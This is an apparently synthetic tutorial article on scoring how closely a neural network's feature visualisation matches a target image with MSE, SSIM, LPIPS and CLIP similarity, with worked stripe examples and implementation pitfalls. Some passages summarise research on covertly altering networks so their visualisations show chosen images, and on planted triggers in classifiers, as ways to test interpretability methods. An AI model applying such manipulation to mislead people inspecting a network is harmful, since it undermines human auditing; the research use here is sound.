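# Measuring how closely a feature visualisation resembles a target image: MSE, SSIM, LPIPS and CLIP similarity

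## What a feature visualisation is and when it has a target image

A feature visualisation is an image that a computer synthesises to strongly activate one chosen part of a neural network for vision. Researchers use such images as a guide to what that part responds to. Usually nobody knows beforehand what the image should look like, but in a few kinds of study somebody does, and researchers can then measure how closely the visualisation resembles that target image. They can use mean squared error (MSE), the structural similarity index (SSIM), learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), or the similarity of the two images under CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. These four measures can give conflicting results for the same visualisation because they compare different things.

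### Raising the activation of one unit

A vision network processes an image in layers, and each layer consists of many neurons. The number that a neuron outputs for a given image is its activation. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position of the image, the outputs of one filter across all positions form a channel. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, note that the literature uses "unit" for either a single neuron or a single channel. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, work with something more general, a direction. They write g(x) for the list of activations that an image x produces at some layer, pick a fixed list of weights v, and define the response as

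f(x) = v · g(x),

which means: multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. If v holds a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, f is an ordinary neuron. With other weights it is a blend of many. *SALVE* (2025) applies visualisation to features of a related sort, which a sparse autoencoder (a second network that breaks a layer's activations into separate components) extracts from a layer.

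The older way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones with the highest activation. Feature visualisation builds the image from scratch. As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) sets out, the network's weights stay frozen and only the image changes. The procedure starts from random noise and computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the image, which gives, for every pixel, how much the activation would rise if that pixel's value went up slightly. Then it moves all the pixels a small step in that direction:

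x ← x + ε · ∂f/∂x,

where ε is the step size. Bareeva and colleagues repeat this between 100 and 3,000 times, depending on the network. It is the training procedure turned around, since training adjusts the weights and leaves the images alone.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, argue that synthesising an image, rather than relying on photographs, separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. The photographs that activate a unit for animal faces most strongly will contain plenty of grass, and the photographs alone don't show whether the grass contributes to the response. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, are less confident that synthesis solves this. They argue that standard visualisation does nothing to discourage such background features, so grass can appear in the synthetic image too.

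### Keeping the image readable

The procedure mostly fails when run exactly as described. Olah and colleagues report that it produces an image full of fine, meaningless high-frequency patterns that the unit responds to strongly. They consider these patterns closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, odd-looking changes that cause a network to make mistakes. They don't claim to fully explain the patterns, but they suspect operations inside the network that skip pixels or pool them together, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Getting a readable picture therefore requires regularisation, which means adding constraints that favour natural-looking images. Two regularisation techniques matter most here.

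The first is to optimise in Fourier space. Any image is a sum of waves, with low-frequency waves for broad shading and high-frequency ones for edges and grain. The optimiser adjusts the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels, after rescaling them so that all frequencies have equal energy. Olah and colleagues also remove the correlation between colours. The rescaling leaves the set of best images unchanged but changes the direction of steepest ascent, and in practice far less noise builds up. Olah and colleagues could not tell for sure whether it only speeds up the optimisation or also leads it to a different local maximum.

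The other technique is to disturb the image at random before every step. Olah and colleagues padded it by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16, scaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding off, and they did this for 2,560 steps. A noise pattern that works only at one exact alignment with the filters loses its effect under this treatment, while a recognisable ear or wheel survives it. With both techniques in place the update becomes

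q ← q + ε · ∂f(r(η(q)))/∂q,

where q is the list of wave strengths, η turns them into an image and r applies the random disturbance.

Later variants constrain the image further. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses one called MACO, which fixes the magnitude of each wave and optimises only its phase, roughly where its crests fall. Another approach is to search only among images that a generative model can produce. Those results look the most photographic, but it is hard to tell what came from the network and what came from the generator. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) raises a similar concern about all hand-designed regularisers, which may introduce biases from outside the network. A visualisation's score therefore depends on both the unit and the method used to generate the image.

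### Two runs, two images

Visualising the same unit twice produces two different images, because the starting noise and the random disturbances during optimisation differ. The activation, as a function of the image, has many separate peaks, and gradient ascent only climbs to a local one, so a different start can end on a different peak.

Some of the differences are trivial. A channel applies the same filter at every position, so if the objective is the activation of the whole channel, an eye in the top left corner counts about as much as one in the middle, and the layout of each run is largely random. Other differences show the range of things a unit responds to, which a single image would show only in part. When Olah and colleagues added a term that pushes several visualisations of one unit apart, the images for one unit in the classifier GoogLeNet showed several types of ball, and those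 for another showed cats, foxes and cars.

Bareeva and colleagues measured how much visualisations of the same unit vary between runs. They took ten output units of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and compared one visualisation of each with those from 100 independent runs, both on the original network and on a copy in which they had altered a different unit. The average CLIP similarity, for which 1 is the maximum, was at least 0.89 in every comparison except one (the hammerhead shark unit, at 0.82). The average mean squared error, for which 0 means identical, was between 0.14 and 0.20. Visualisations of the same ten units were at least as close to an unrelated photograph of a Dalmatian, with errors of 0.12 to 0.14. Compared pixel by pixel, two visualisations of the same unit can therefore differ as much as pictures of different things. Because a single visualisation is only one sample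 of the possible results, Bareeva and colleagues average their similarity scores over repeated runs.

### Where a target comes from

For most units there is nothing to compare a feature visualisation with. Geirhos and colleagues point out that training ties each unit in a classifier's last layer to a known class, whereas hidden units have no such ground truth. Even in the last layer, the ground truth is only a word, such as "feather". Many different images would show a feather equally well, so no single image is the correct target.

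Researchers who want to rank visualisation methods in this situation have to rely on indirect evidence. Görgün and colleagues checked whether classifiers assign the visualisation to the right class, compared the overall statistics of synthetic and real images, and asked 58 people to rate and describe the results. They write that exhaustive benchmarks and clearly defined metrics are "currently still amiss". A fixed target image, meaning a single picture to compare the visualisation with, exists only in special cases.

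One such case is deliberate alteration, in which researchers change a network so that one unit's visualisation moves closer to a picture they chose, while the unit responds to ordinary photographs much as before. The target is the strictest kind, one particular image with known pixels. Bareeva and colleagues' targets included a drawn cross for the "zero" unit of a small digit classifier, a Dalmatian with a green tennis ball for the "wolf spider" unit of ResNet-50, and sea lions on rocks for the "broccoli" unit of a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches).

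The visualisations resembled their targets in different ways. The small digit network produced a near-perfect copy of the cross. ResNet-50 reproduced the Dalmatian's eyes, its fur and the green of the ball, but not the composition of the photograph. The transformer mainly reproduced the composition, with sea-lion-like shapes in a rocky scene against blue. In another experiment, the target was a photograph of a gentoo penguin, and the visualisation showed a clearly different penguin of the same species in a similar pose. The visualisation method also affected the result. When Bareeva and colleagues visualised the altered broccoli unit with MACO, the sea lions appeared as repeated tiles, which they attributed to MACO zooming in on a fifth to a quarter of the image at each step.

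This kind of target deliberately differs from what the unit responds to in real photographs. Resemblance to it measures how well the alteration worked, not faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation reflects what a unit responds to on real inputs.

A planted trigger comes closer to testing an explanation. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier to link 12 triggers of their choosing with wrong answers, for example a smiley emoji with "bullfrog", so they knew what a good visualisation of the network ought to show. But the target is looser. Some triggers were small patches that could appear anywhere in an image, so a visualisation might show the smiley at any position. Others were styles such as jaguar fur or wood grain, which have a texture but no fixed layout. The rest were everyday objects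 such as forks, where the target is again a word. The network had also learned some links much better than others. The smiley produced the wrong answer 95.8 per cent of the time, and a fork 30.8 per cent. If a visualisation shows no fork, the method may have failed, or the network may never have relied much on forks.

Casper and colleagues asked people to pick the true trigger from eight options after seeing the visualisations, and had CLIP do the same matching automatically. They did not compute a pixel score. People did better and more consistently than CLIP, but no single method got them past 50 per cent (guessing gives 12.5), and feature visualisations in Fourier space were among the worst. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which covers a follow-up contest, describes tests with planted triggers as a "basic sanity check". That seems about right, because planting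 a trigger tends to create a strong association.

The last source of targets is reconstruction, which Olah and colleagues trace to work by Mahendran and Vedaldi in 2015. The researcher feeds a photograph into the network, records the activations at some layer, and then searches for a new image that produces the same activations. The photograph is the target. Strictly speaking, this is related to feature visualisation but not an example of it, since the aim is to match a whole set of activations, not to maximise one unit. A mismatch also means something different here, because a layer discards part of its input and the reconstruction is meant to show which part. A reconstruction with the right objects in slightly wrong places may therefore be an accurate record of what the layer retained.

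### Four measures and two networks

Two of the four measures work on the images themselves:

- MSE is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels, and lower means closer.
- SSIM compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small neighbourhoods, and higher means closer, with 1 for identical images.

LPIPS and CLIP similarity each use their own network to compare images, and it helps to keep this scoring network distinct from the network being explained. CLIP represents a whole image as a vector, a list of numbers called an embedding. CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. This equals the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. It is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

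- LPIPS is a weighted distance between the activations that two images produce in a scoring network, often AlexNet, an early image classifier, and lower means closer.
- CLIP image similarity is the cosine between the CLIP embeddings of two images, and higher means closer.

Results from Görgün and colleagues illustrate why a separate scoring network is useful. ResNet-50, the network being explained, correctly classified 100 per cent of the images made by DeepInversion, a method that synthesises images of whole classes. CLIP correctly classified only 29.9 per cent of the same images, compared with 69.1 per cent of real photographs. In the penguin experiment, however, Bareeva and colleagues explained one version of CLIP and scored the results with a smaller one, so a high similarity there may partly reflect quirks that the two share.

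Bareeva and colleagues report all four measures on the visualisations of altered units in five networks. They rely on CLIP similarity and LPIPS in the main text and add MSE and SSIM in an appendix. In the Dalmatian example, the visualisation has the fur, the eyes and the green, but in the wrong arrangement. Whether it counts as close to the target depends on whether the two images should share pixels, local patterns, texture and parts, or only a subject.

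## Mean squared error and structural similarity

MSE and SSIM are fixed formulas that use no trained network, so a few lines of algebra are enough to predict most of the odd results they give on feature visualisations.

### The average squared difference

Suppose the target image has pixel values x₁ to x_N and the visualisation has values y₁ to y_N. Then

MSE = (1/N) · Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)².

MSE depends on the scale the software uses for pixel values. It lies between 0 and 1 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, and is 65,025 times larger on the older scale of 0 to 255, so an MSE of 309 on the older scale is about 0.005 on the other. Engineers often report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) instead, which is 10 · log₁₀(L²/MSE), where L is the range of the pixel values. Wang and Bovik (2009) point out in *Mean Squared Error* that PSNR helps when images have different ranges but otherwise adds no information.

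Splitting MSE into parts makes it easier to see what drives it. Write μ₁ and μ₂ for the average pixel values of the target and the visualisation. The variance of an image, σ₁² or σ₂², is the average squared distance of its pixels from its own average, and it measures contrast (σ₁ and σ₂, the square roots, are the standard deviations). The covariance σ₁₂ is the average product of the two images' deviations at the same position. It is positive if both images tend to be bright in the same places, negative if one tends to be bright where the other is dark, and near zero if the two patterns have nothing to do with each other. The pixel differences have mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂, and an average square always equals the squared mean plus the variance. So

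MSE = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂.

Nilsson and Akenine-Möller, who use this identity in *Understanding SSIM* (2020), credit it to Horé and Ziou.

If a visualisation has the target's average brightness but an unrelated pattern, the first and last terms vanish, leaving σ₁² + σ₂². A uniform grey image of the same brightness has no contrast, so σ₂² vanishes too and its error is only σ₁². The grey image is therefore closer to the target than the visualisation is, by the visualisation's σ₂². If the target and the visualisation have equal contrast, the grey image has half the visualisation's error.

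A visualisation that partly resembles the target can still have a higher error than the blank image. It beats the blank image only if 2σ₁₂ is larger than σ₂². For a visualisation with the same contrast as the target, this requires a pixel-by-pixel correlation above 0.5, which is hard to reach when the right objects appear in the wrong places. Lowering the contrast helps here as well. At a correlation of 0.3, the full-contrast visualisation has an error of 1.4 times the target's variance, and the blank image has 1.0. Fading the visualisation to 30 per cent of the target's contrast gives 0.91, the lowest error that changing the contrast can achieve. MSE therefore favours faded images whenever the match is imperfect, which is nearly always the case with feature visualisations.

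Wang and Bovik's objections to MSE are more general. They list several assumptions behind it that fail for pictures. Shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way doesn't change the MSE, although it destroys everything a person would recognise. The sign of an error doesn't affect MSE either. They made one copy of a photograph by adding a constant to every pixel, and another by randomly adding or subtracting the same constant at each pixel. Both copies had an MSE of 400 (for pixel values from 0 to 255), but the first was only slightly brighter than the original and the second was covered in noise.

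Their results on geometric changes matter more for feature visualisation, because a visualisation's layout can differ from its target's far more than a shifted digit differs from the original. A blurred portrait of Einstein had an MSE of 308, while the sharp portrait, moved slightly to the right, had an MSE of 871. In another test they made 2,430 copies of ten printed digits by shifting, scaling, rotating and blurring them, then matched each copy to the original with the lowest MSE. The match was wrong 40.4 per cent of the time.

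### Brightness, contrast and structure in a small window

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, introduced SSIM to grade damaged photographs against the originals. They assumed that human vision is highly adapted to picking out structure in a scene. A change in overall brightness or contrast should then cost little, and a change in the local pattern should cost a lot. SSIM makes three comparisons, using the same averages, variances and covariance as above but computed inside a small window:

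- brightness: l = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)
- contrast: c = (2σ₁σ₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)
- structure: s = (σ₁₂ + C₂/2) / (σ₁σ₂ + C₂/2)

The structure term is essentially the correlation between the two patches. Multiplying the three together gives the usual form:

SSIM = l · (2σ₁₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂).

C₁ and C₂ keep the fractions stable when a patch is nearly black or nearly uniform. Their standard values are (0.01L)² and (0.03L)², or 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixels between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues call the choice "somewhat arbitrary" and found that it made little difference in their experiments on compressed photographs. It matters more for unrelated images, as the stripes below show.

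The window measures 11 by 11 pixels and has Gaussian weights with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, so pixels count less the farther they are from its centre. It moves across the image one pixel at a time, and each position gives a local SSIM value. These values form a map of where the images agree, and the score is the average of the map.

SSIM has more in common with MSE than this description suggests. Let E be the MSE inside the window after removing the difference in average brightness, so that E = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂. Then the second factor of SSIM equals

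1 − E / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂).

In other words, it is one minus the squared error relative to the contrast in the two patches. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller cite Dosselmann and Yang, who compared SSIM, without its constants, with an MSE computed over the same windows. One predicted the other closely on a range of images (R² between 0.93 and 1.0, where 1 is perfect prediction). Nilsson and Akenine-Möller take this as a reason to doubt that SSIM models perception at all.

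Dividing by local contrast still makes a large difference over a whole image. Wang and colleagues started from a noisy photograph with an SSIM of 0.30 and searched for the images with the highest and lowest SSIM at the same MSE. The highest-scoring image they found, at 0.93, preserved the local structures of the original very well. The lowest-scoring, at −0.54, changed them dramatically, in some places swapping light and dark.

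SSIM can be negative, as the −0.54 above shows. Its range runs from just above −1 to 1, although descriptions often give it as 0 to 1. *DSSIM* (2022), on a version of SSIM for floating-point data, explains that a negative value requires a negative covariance (assuming no negative pixel values). This is rare when one image is a damaged copy of the other, because damage seldom turns light into dark. But a feature visualisation isn't a damaged copy of its target. Where the two patterns are unrelated, negative covariance is about as likely as positive, so many windows can score below zero even if the average stays above it.

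### A worked example with stripes

A simple pattern shows the effect of each kind of mismatch. The target consists of narrow vertical stripes that alternate between 0.2 and 0.8, and a single window covers the whole pattern with equal weights. The pattern's mean is 0.5 and its variance is 0.09. C₁ is 0.0001 and C₂ is 0.0009.

| Image compared with the stripes | MSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Same stripes, shifted by one stripe | 0.36 | −0.99 |
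| Same stripes, turned to run horizontally | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| Uniform grey at 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Same stripes at half contrast | 0.0225 | 0.80 |
| Same stripes, brightened by 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The shifted copy has the same average and variance as the target, but every light stripe now falls on a dark one, so the covariance is −0.09. MSE is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.36. The brightness term of SSIM is 1, so SSIM is (−0.18 + 0.0009) / (0.18 + 0.0009), or about −0.99. Both measures rank the shifted copy last, behind a grey rectangle with no stripes, although a person would call it the same pattern as the target.

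For the grey rectangle, the covariance and the second variance are zero, so MSE is 0.09 and SSIM is 0.0009 / 0.0909, about 0.01. The half-contrast copy alternates between 0.35 and 0.65, with a variance of 0.0225 and a covariance of 0.045, so MSE is 0.0225 and SSIM is 0.0909 / 0.1134, about 0.80. Brightening changes only the average, which adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the MSE and lowers the brightness term of SSIM to 0.6001 / 0.6101, about 0.98.

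MSE and SSIM rank the five images identically but space the scores differently. Both altered but aligned copies score near the top of the SSIM scale. The grey rectangle and the horizontal stripes have almost the same SSIM score, although their MSEs differ by a factor of two.

### The advantage of smooth images under SSIM

The horizontal stripes are a clean case of an unrelated texture, since their covariance with the target is exactly zero. When that happens the SSIM formula reduces to

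SSIM = l · C₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂).

The visualisation's contrast, σ₂², now appears only in the denominator, so any texture that isn't aligned with the target lowers the score. In the stripe example, removing that texture raises the score only from 0.005 to 0.01, because the target's contrast still keeps the fraction small.

The gain is much larger where the target itself is nearly uniform, such as a patch of sky or an out-of-focus background. Suppose a patch has a standard deviation of 0.03, a tenth of that of the stripes, so its variance is 0.0009, equal to C₂. An unrelated texture with the contrast of the stripes gives 0.0009 / 0.0918, again about 0.01. A uniform patch of the right brightness gives 0.0009 / 0.0018, which is 0.5. A smooth visualisation can therefore score fairly well on the nearly uniform parts of a target without reproducing anything in it. Feature visualisations often cover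 the whole frame with texture, so they are at a disadvantage against almost any blurry image.

SSIM and MSE favour different contrasts once the alignment is better than chance. At a correlation of 0.3 in a high-contrast window, a visualisation with the target's contrast gets an SSIM of about 0.3, and a uniform patch gets close to zero. Fading the visualisation to 30 per cent of that contrast, which minimises MSE, lowers its SSIM to about 0.17. Wang and Bovik give a related example, in which they restored a blurred, noisy photograph with two filters. The filter designed to minimise MSE gave an MSE of 1,064 and an SSIM of 0.35. The one designed to maximise a form of SSIM gave 1,116 and 0.38, and its result looked crisper and kept more detail.

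### Odd cases

Wang and colleagues define SSIM for image patches that are already aligned, and Wang and Bovik list its sensitivity to small movements as a drawback. The Einstein portrait scored 0.64 when blurred but only about 0.40 when shifted slightly left or right. With a variant that compares wavelet coefficients (measurements of local waves at several scales and orientations), the shifted portraits scored 0.93. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller doubt that tolerating small movements is always an improvement, since a game designer usually wants an object's edges in exactly the right place.

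They also collected cases in which ordinary SSIM disagrees with what people see. One compares uniform mid-grey with a checkerboard of single black and white pixels. The two can look identical from a normal distance, but their SSIM is 0.0036. Swapping black and white in the checkerboard gives an SSIM of −0.9964, the same effect as with the shifted stripes, except that the eye can't detect this change.

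SSIM's brightness term exaggerates small differences in dark areas because it depends on relative differences. Wang and colleagues justify this by Weber's law, under which the smallest noticeable change in brightness grows with the background brightness. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller reply that the law applies to a change seen against a background within one image, not to a comparison between two images. A black image and one at a tenth of full brightness have an SSIM of about 0.01. For a black image and one only 2 levels brighter out of 255, which few people could tell apart, the score is about 0.62. The same 2-level difference from white leaves the score at almost exactly 1.

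SSIM has the opposite problem at high-contrast edges. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller found SSIM values close to 1 in a wide band around edges, even though the noise was equally strong across the whole image. This follows from the identity with E, where an edge inside the window makes the denominator large, so the same error lowers SSIM less. A visualisation with one bold outline in the right place could therefore score well all along that outline, whatever the texture on either side.

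### Settings that change the score

Two programs can return different SSIM scores for the same pair of images. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity*, Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared about a dozen implementations. FFmpeg, a video tool, uses a window of 8 by 8 pixels and moves it 4 pixels at a time, while TensorFlow uses a Gaussian window. Programs also differ in how they treat image borders and whether they shrink large images before comparing them. The scores usually differ only slightly, but on one set of 3,000 distorted pictures, the rank correlation between SSIM and human ratings ranged from 0.61 to 0.76 depending on the program. Venkataramanan and colleagues attribute the higher correlations mainly to shrinking the images first.

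Image size matters because the window has a fixed size in pixels. The stripe figures hold only while several stripes fit inside the window. If each stripe is much wider than the window, most windows contain no edge, both patches are uniform, and only the brightness term differs from 1. Away from the edges, the shifted copy then scores 0.47 instead of −0.99, and the grey rectangle averages about 0.79 instead of 0.01. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller saw a similar effect when they compared a smooth gradient with its mirror image. The structure term was 0.86 at 256 by 256 pixels and −0.90 at 16 by 16, although only the resolution differed. Resizing a visualisation and its target before scoring them therefore affects which details count as structure.

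SSIM implementations also differ in how they handle colour. Most compare only luminance, using a greyscale version of the image. Others score the colour channels separately and combine the results, typically with 80 per cent of the weight on luminance. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller made pairs of plainly different colours that scored about 0.99 after conversion to grey, and they advise against using SSIM on colour images. In the Dalmatian example, a greyscale SSIM can't detect that the tennis ball is green.

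The most damaging mistake is setting L incorrectly. If the pixels run from 0 to 1 but L is set to 255, C₁ becomes 6.5 and C₂ becomes 58.5, which are much larger than the other terms in the formula. The shifted stripes then score 0.99 instead of −0.99. A suspiciously high SSIM between unrelated images is a good reason to check L first.

Scores can be compared within a study that computes them the same way for every image. But an SSIM of 0.3 in one paper and 0.4 in another can't be ranked unless both papers report the window, image size, colour handling and pixel range.

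### Where the two measures work well

Wang and Bovik criticise MSE but don't recommend abandoning it. It has no settings beyond the pixel scale and takes very little computation. Its square root is also a proper distance, so two visualisations that are both very close to the target must be close to each other. SSIM doesn't have that guarantee, but its map of local scores shows where two images differ.

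Both metrics are also easy to audit, because every result in this section can be checked by hand. Wang and colleagues designed SSIM without training, so it has no learned quirks in common with the network being explained, as CLIP might have had in the penguin experiment.

MSE and SSIM suit targets that a visualisation is supposed to reproduce almost exactly, such as the drawn cross that Bareeva and colleagues planted in a small digit classifier. Position was part of what the researchers wanted to control, so a cross in the wrong corner is a partial failure. For such targets, an SSIM close to 1 is strong evidence of a copy, and so is an MSE close to 0 unless the target is faint. A uniform image at the target's average brightness has an MSE equal to the target's variance, which is small for a faint target, so even a blank image would have a low error. A visualisation whose MSE is above the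 target's variance is a worse match, by this measure, than a blank image.

A poor score is much harder to interpret, because the visualisation might show the wrong thing or the right thing shifted by a few pixels.

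## LPIPS with AlexNet and CLIP image similarity

LPIPS and CLIP similarity compare activations instead of pixels, so a pattern can count as the same even if its pixels don't line up exactly. LPIPS keeps a coarse map of where each activation occurred, but a CLIP embedding doesn't.

### LPIPS step by step

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, built LPIPS on image classifiers that already existed. To compare a visualisation with its target, the program does the following:

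1. It passes both images through AlexNet and keeps the activations of the five convolutional layers. Each position in a layer has a list of activations, one per channel.
2. It divides each list by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares), so that every list has length 1.
3. At each position it subtracts one image's list from the other's, multiplies each channel's difference by a weight for that channel, squares the results and adds them up.
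4. It averages these sums over all positions in the layer.
5. It adds the five layer averages together.

As a formula,

LPIPS = Σ_l (1 / (H_l · W_l)) · Σ_{h,w} ‖ w_l ⊙ (a_{l,h,w} − b_{l,h,w}) ‖²,

where a and b are the two normalised lists at row h and column w of layer l, the layer has H_l rows and W_l columns, w_l holds the channel weights, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

Because step 2 normalises the activations, LPIPS compares the relative strengths of the channels at each position and ignores their overall strength. If a visualisation contains a faint version of the target's texture, its list of activations can nearly match the target's after normalisation, even though the original activations differ in size.

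Steps 3 and 4 are similar to MSE. In *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2021) write LPIPS as a weighted MSE between normalised activation maps. Like MSE, it compares only corresponding positions, and they argue that it therefore can't properly handle texture, where repeated elements vary at random in place, size and orientation. They used LPIPS with VGG, a larger classifier, but the formula is the same for AlexNet. Their objection applies to feature visualisations such as the Dalmatian, where the fur had spots but not in the same places as in the target.

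How much a misplaced pattern adds to the LPIPS distance depends on the layer. Neighbouring positions are 4 pixels apart in AlexNet's first layer, 8 in the second and 16 in the other three, and each activation in the fifth layer depends on a region up to 163 pixels wide. A shift of 3 or 4 pixels should therefore change the first layer's activations considerably and the later layers' much less.

### A worked comparison

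Suppose a layer has only two channels, and at one position the target produces the activations (3, 4) and the visualisation produces (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, so scaling them to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The differences are −0.2 and 0.2, and their squares add up to 0.08.

The cosine of the angle between the two lists is (3·4 + 4·3) / (5·5) = 0.96, and 0.08 is exactly twice 1 − 0.96. This holds for any two lists of length 1, because

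‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 a·b = 2(1 − cosine).

With equal weights, LPIPS is a cosine comparison repeated at every position. If c_l is the average cosine in layer l, the score is 2 · Σ_l (1 − c_l). CLIP similarity is a single cosine comparison for the whole image.

If the channels have weights of 1 and 0.5, the sum becomes 0.04 + 0.25 · 0.04 = 0.05, because the weights are inside the square. Ding and colleagues put the weights outside the square, where the same values would give 0.04 + 0.5 · 0.04 = 0.06. The two forms can express the same measure, but weights copied from the first form to the second have to be squared, and copying in the other direction requires taking their square roots.

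LPIPS can also exceed 1. With equal weights, an average cosine of 0.9 in every layer gives 2 · 5 · 0.1 = 1, and an average of 0.8 gives 2. AlexNet replaces negative activations with zero, so no local cosine can fall below 0, and the equal-weight score can't exceed 10. Other weights change that maximum, but nothing fixes it at 1. An LPIPS of 0.5 is therefore not halfway between identical and unrelated, and "1 minus LPIPS" is not a similarity on a scale from 0 to 1.

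### The channel weights and the choice of AlexNet

Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to people's choices about which of two distorted copies of a small image patch looked closer to the original. They left AlexNet unchanged and adjusted only the 1,152 channel weights. During fitting, a small extra network turned each pair of distances into a predicted choice. They did not let the weights go below zero, because with a negative weight, a larger difference in that channel would reduce the measured distance between two images.

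More than half of the weights were exactly zero after fitting. In the first layer, where filters respond to simple features such as edges and colours, 79.7 per cent were zero, leaving 13 of 64 channels. In the fifth layer, only 27.7 per cent were zero. The fitted measure therefore does not change with differences that appear only in channels with zero weight.

This calibrated version is the standard one, which Zhang and colleagues call *lin*. The uncalibrated version gives every channel a weight of 1. Zhang and colleagues also tried adjusting all of AlexNet's own weights (*tune*) and training the network from random weights on the human choices alone (*scratch*). On the outputs of real image-processing programs, *tune* matched human choices slightly less often than the uncalibrated network, at 64.3 against 65.0 per cent, while *lin* reached 65.3. These differences are small, so calibration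 looks like a modest refinement, and most of the measure's value comes from the underlying classifier.

The reasons for preferring AlexNet to VGG are mostly practical. Averaged over all the tests, calibrated AlexNet matched people's judgements 69.8 per cent of the time and calibrated VGG 69.2 per cent, but AlexNet's convolutional layers take up 9.1 megabytes and VGG's 58.9. In the official software's notes on PyPI, *Perceptual Similarity Metric and Dataset*, the developers describe AlexNet as the fastest option and the best for scoring finished images. They suggest VGG for changing an image step by step to reduce its LPIPS. A feature visualisation is already finished when a researcher scores it, so by this advice AlexNet is the better choice, unless it is also the network being explained.

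LPIPS scores cannot be compared across networks or between calibrated and uncalibrated variants. The official package also has two versions, 0.0 and 0.1, and the developers ask users to state which one they used.

An error in pixel scale can be harder to notice. The official LPIPS package expects values from −1 to 1. If a program supplies values from 0 to 1, AlexNet receives black as mid-grey and everything at half the contrast. Both images change in the same way, so the score still looks plausible. TorchMetrics has its own implementation with a setting that accepts values from 0 to 1, but it is off by default (*Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS)*).

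### Small images

The number of positions LPIPS compares depends on image size. AlexNet's first layer uses filters 11 pixels wide and moves them 4 pixels at a time, with a border of 2 empty pixels on each side of the image. An image n pixels wide therefore gives (n + 4 − 11)/4 + 1 positions across, with the division rounded down. Pooling then roughly halves the width before the second layer and again before the third, by keeping the largest activation in each 3-by-3 block and moving 2 positions at a time.

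| Layer | Channels | Non-zero weights | Positions at 224 pixels | At 64 pixels | At 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 13 | 55 × 55 | 15 × 15 | 7 × 7 |
| 2 | 192 | 55 | 27 × 27 | 7 × 7 | 3 × 3 |
| 3 | 384 | 166 | 13 × 13 | 3 × 3 | 1 × 1 |
| 4 | 256 | 137 | 13 × 13 | 3 × 3 | 1 × 1 |
| 5 | 256 | 185 | 13 × 13 | 3 × 3 | 1 × 1 |

LPIPS with AlexNet makes 4,261 local comparisons between images 224 pixels wide, but only 61 between images 32 pixels wide. At 32 pixels, each of the last three layers represents the whole image with a single list of activations. LPIPS averages the comparisons within each layer and sums the five averages, so three of the five terms no longer compare different places in the image. The first layer is also coarse, since its 11-pixel filters cover about a third of the image's width.

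LPIPS therefore measures something rather different at 32 pixels than at 224, and the same score may not mean the same thing at both sizes. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights on patches of 64 by 64 pixels, a size between the two. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) classes LPIPS as a patch-level measure of colour and texture that misses layout and pose. At 224 pixels, though, the deeper layers of LPIPS do draw on most of the image.

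AlexNet can't process images smaller than 31 pixels a side, because its second pooling step would receive fewer than the three positions a side it needs. This excludes handwritten digits at their usual 28 pixels. A researcher can enlarge both images first, which restores the full grid of positions, but enlargement adds no detail and makes edges smoother than the ones AlexNet learned from. A report of a score for small images should therefore state the enlarged size.

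### How CLIP turns an image into one embedding

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained several versions of CLIP. The one called ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer that takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into patches of 16 by 16, which gives a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 patches. (ViT-B/32 uses larger patches and has only 49.)

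Each patch holds 768 numbers, one per pixel for each of three colours. The network multiplies them by a learned matrix and adds a learned code for the patch's place in the grid. It also includes one extra vector, the class token, which starts out the same for every image. Each of the 12 layers then updates all 197 vectors, using information from the others to update each one. After the last layer, the network keeps only the class token and converts it into the image's embedding of 512 numbers. Fu and colleagues use 1 minus the cosine between two such embeddings as a distance, which is half the squared distance in the worked example.

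CLIP reduces a 224×224-pixel image to 512 numbers, far fewer than the roughly 485,000 AlexNet activations that LPIPS compares.

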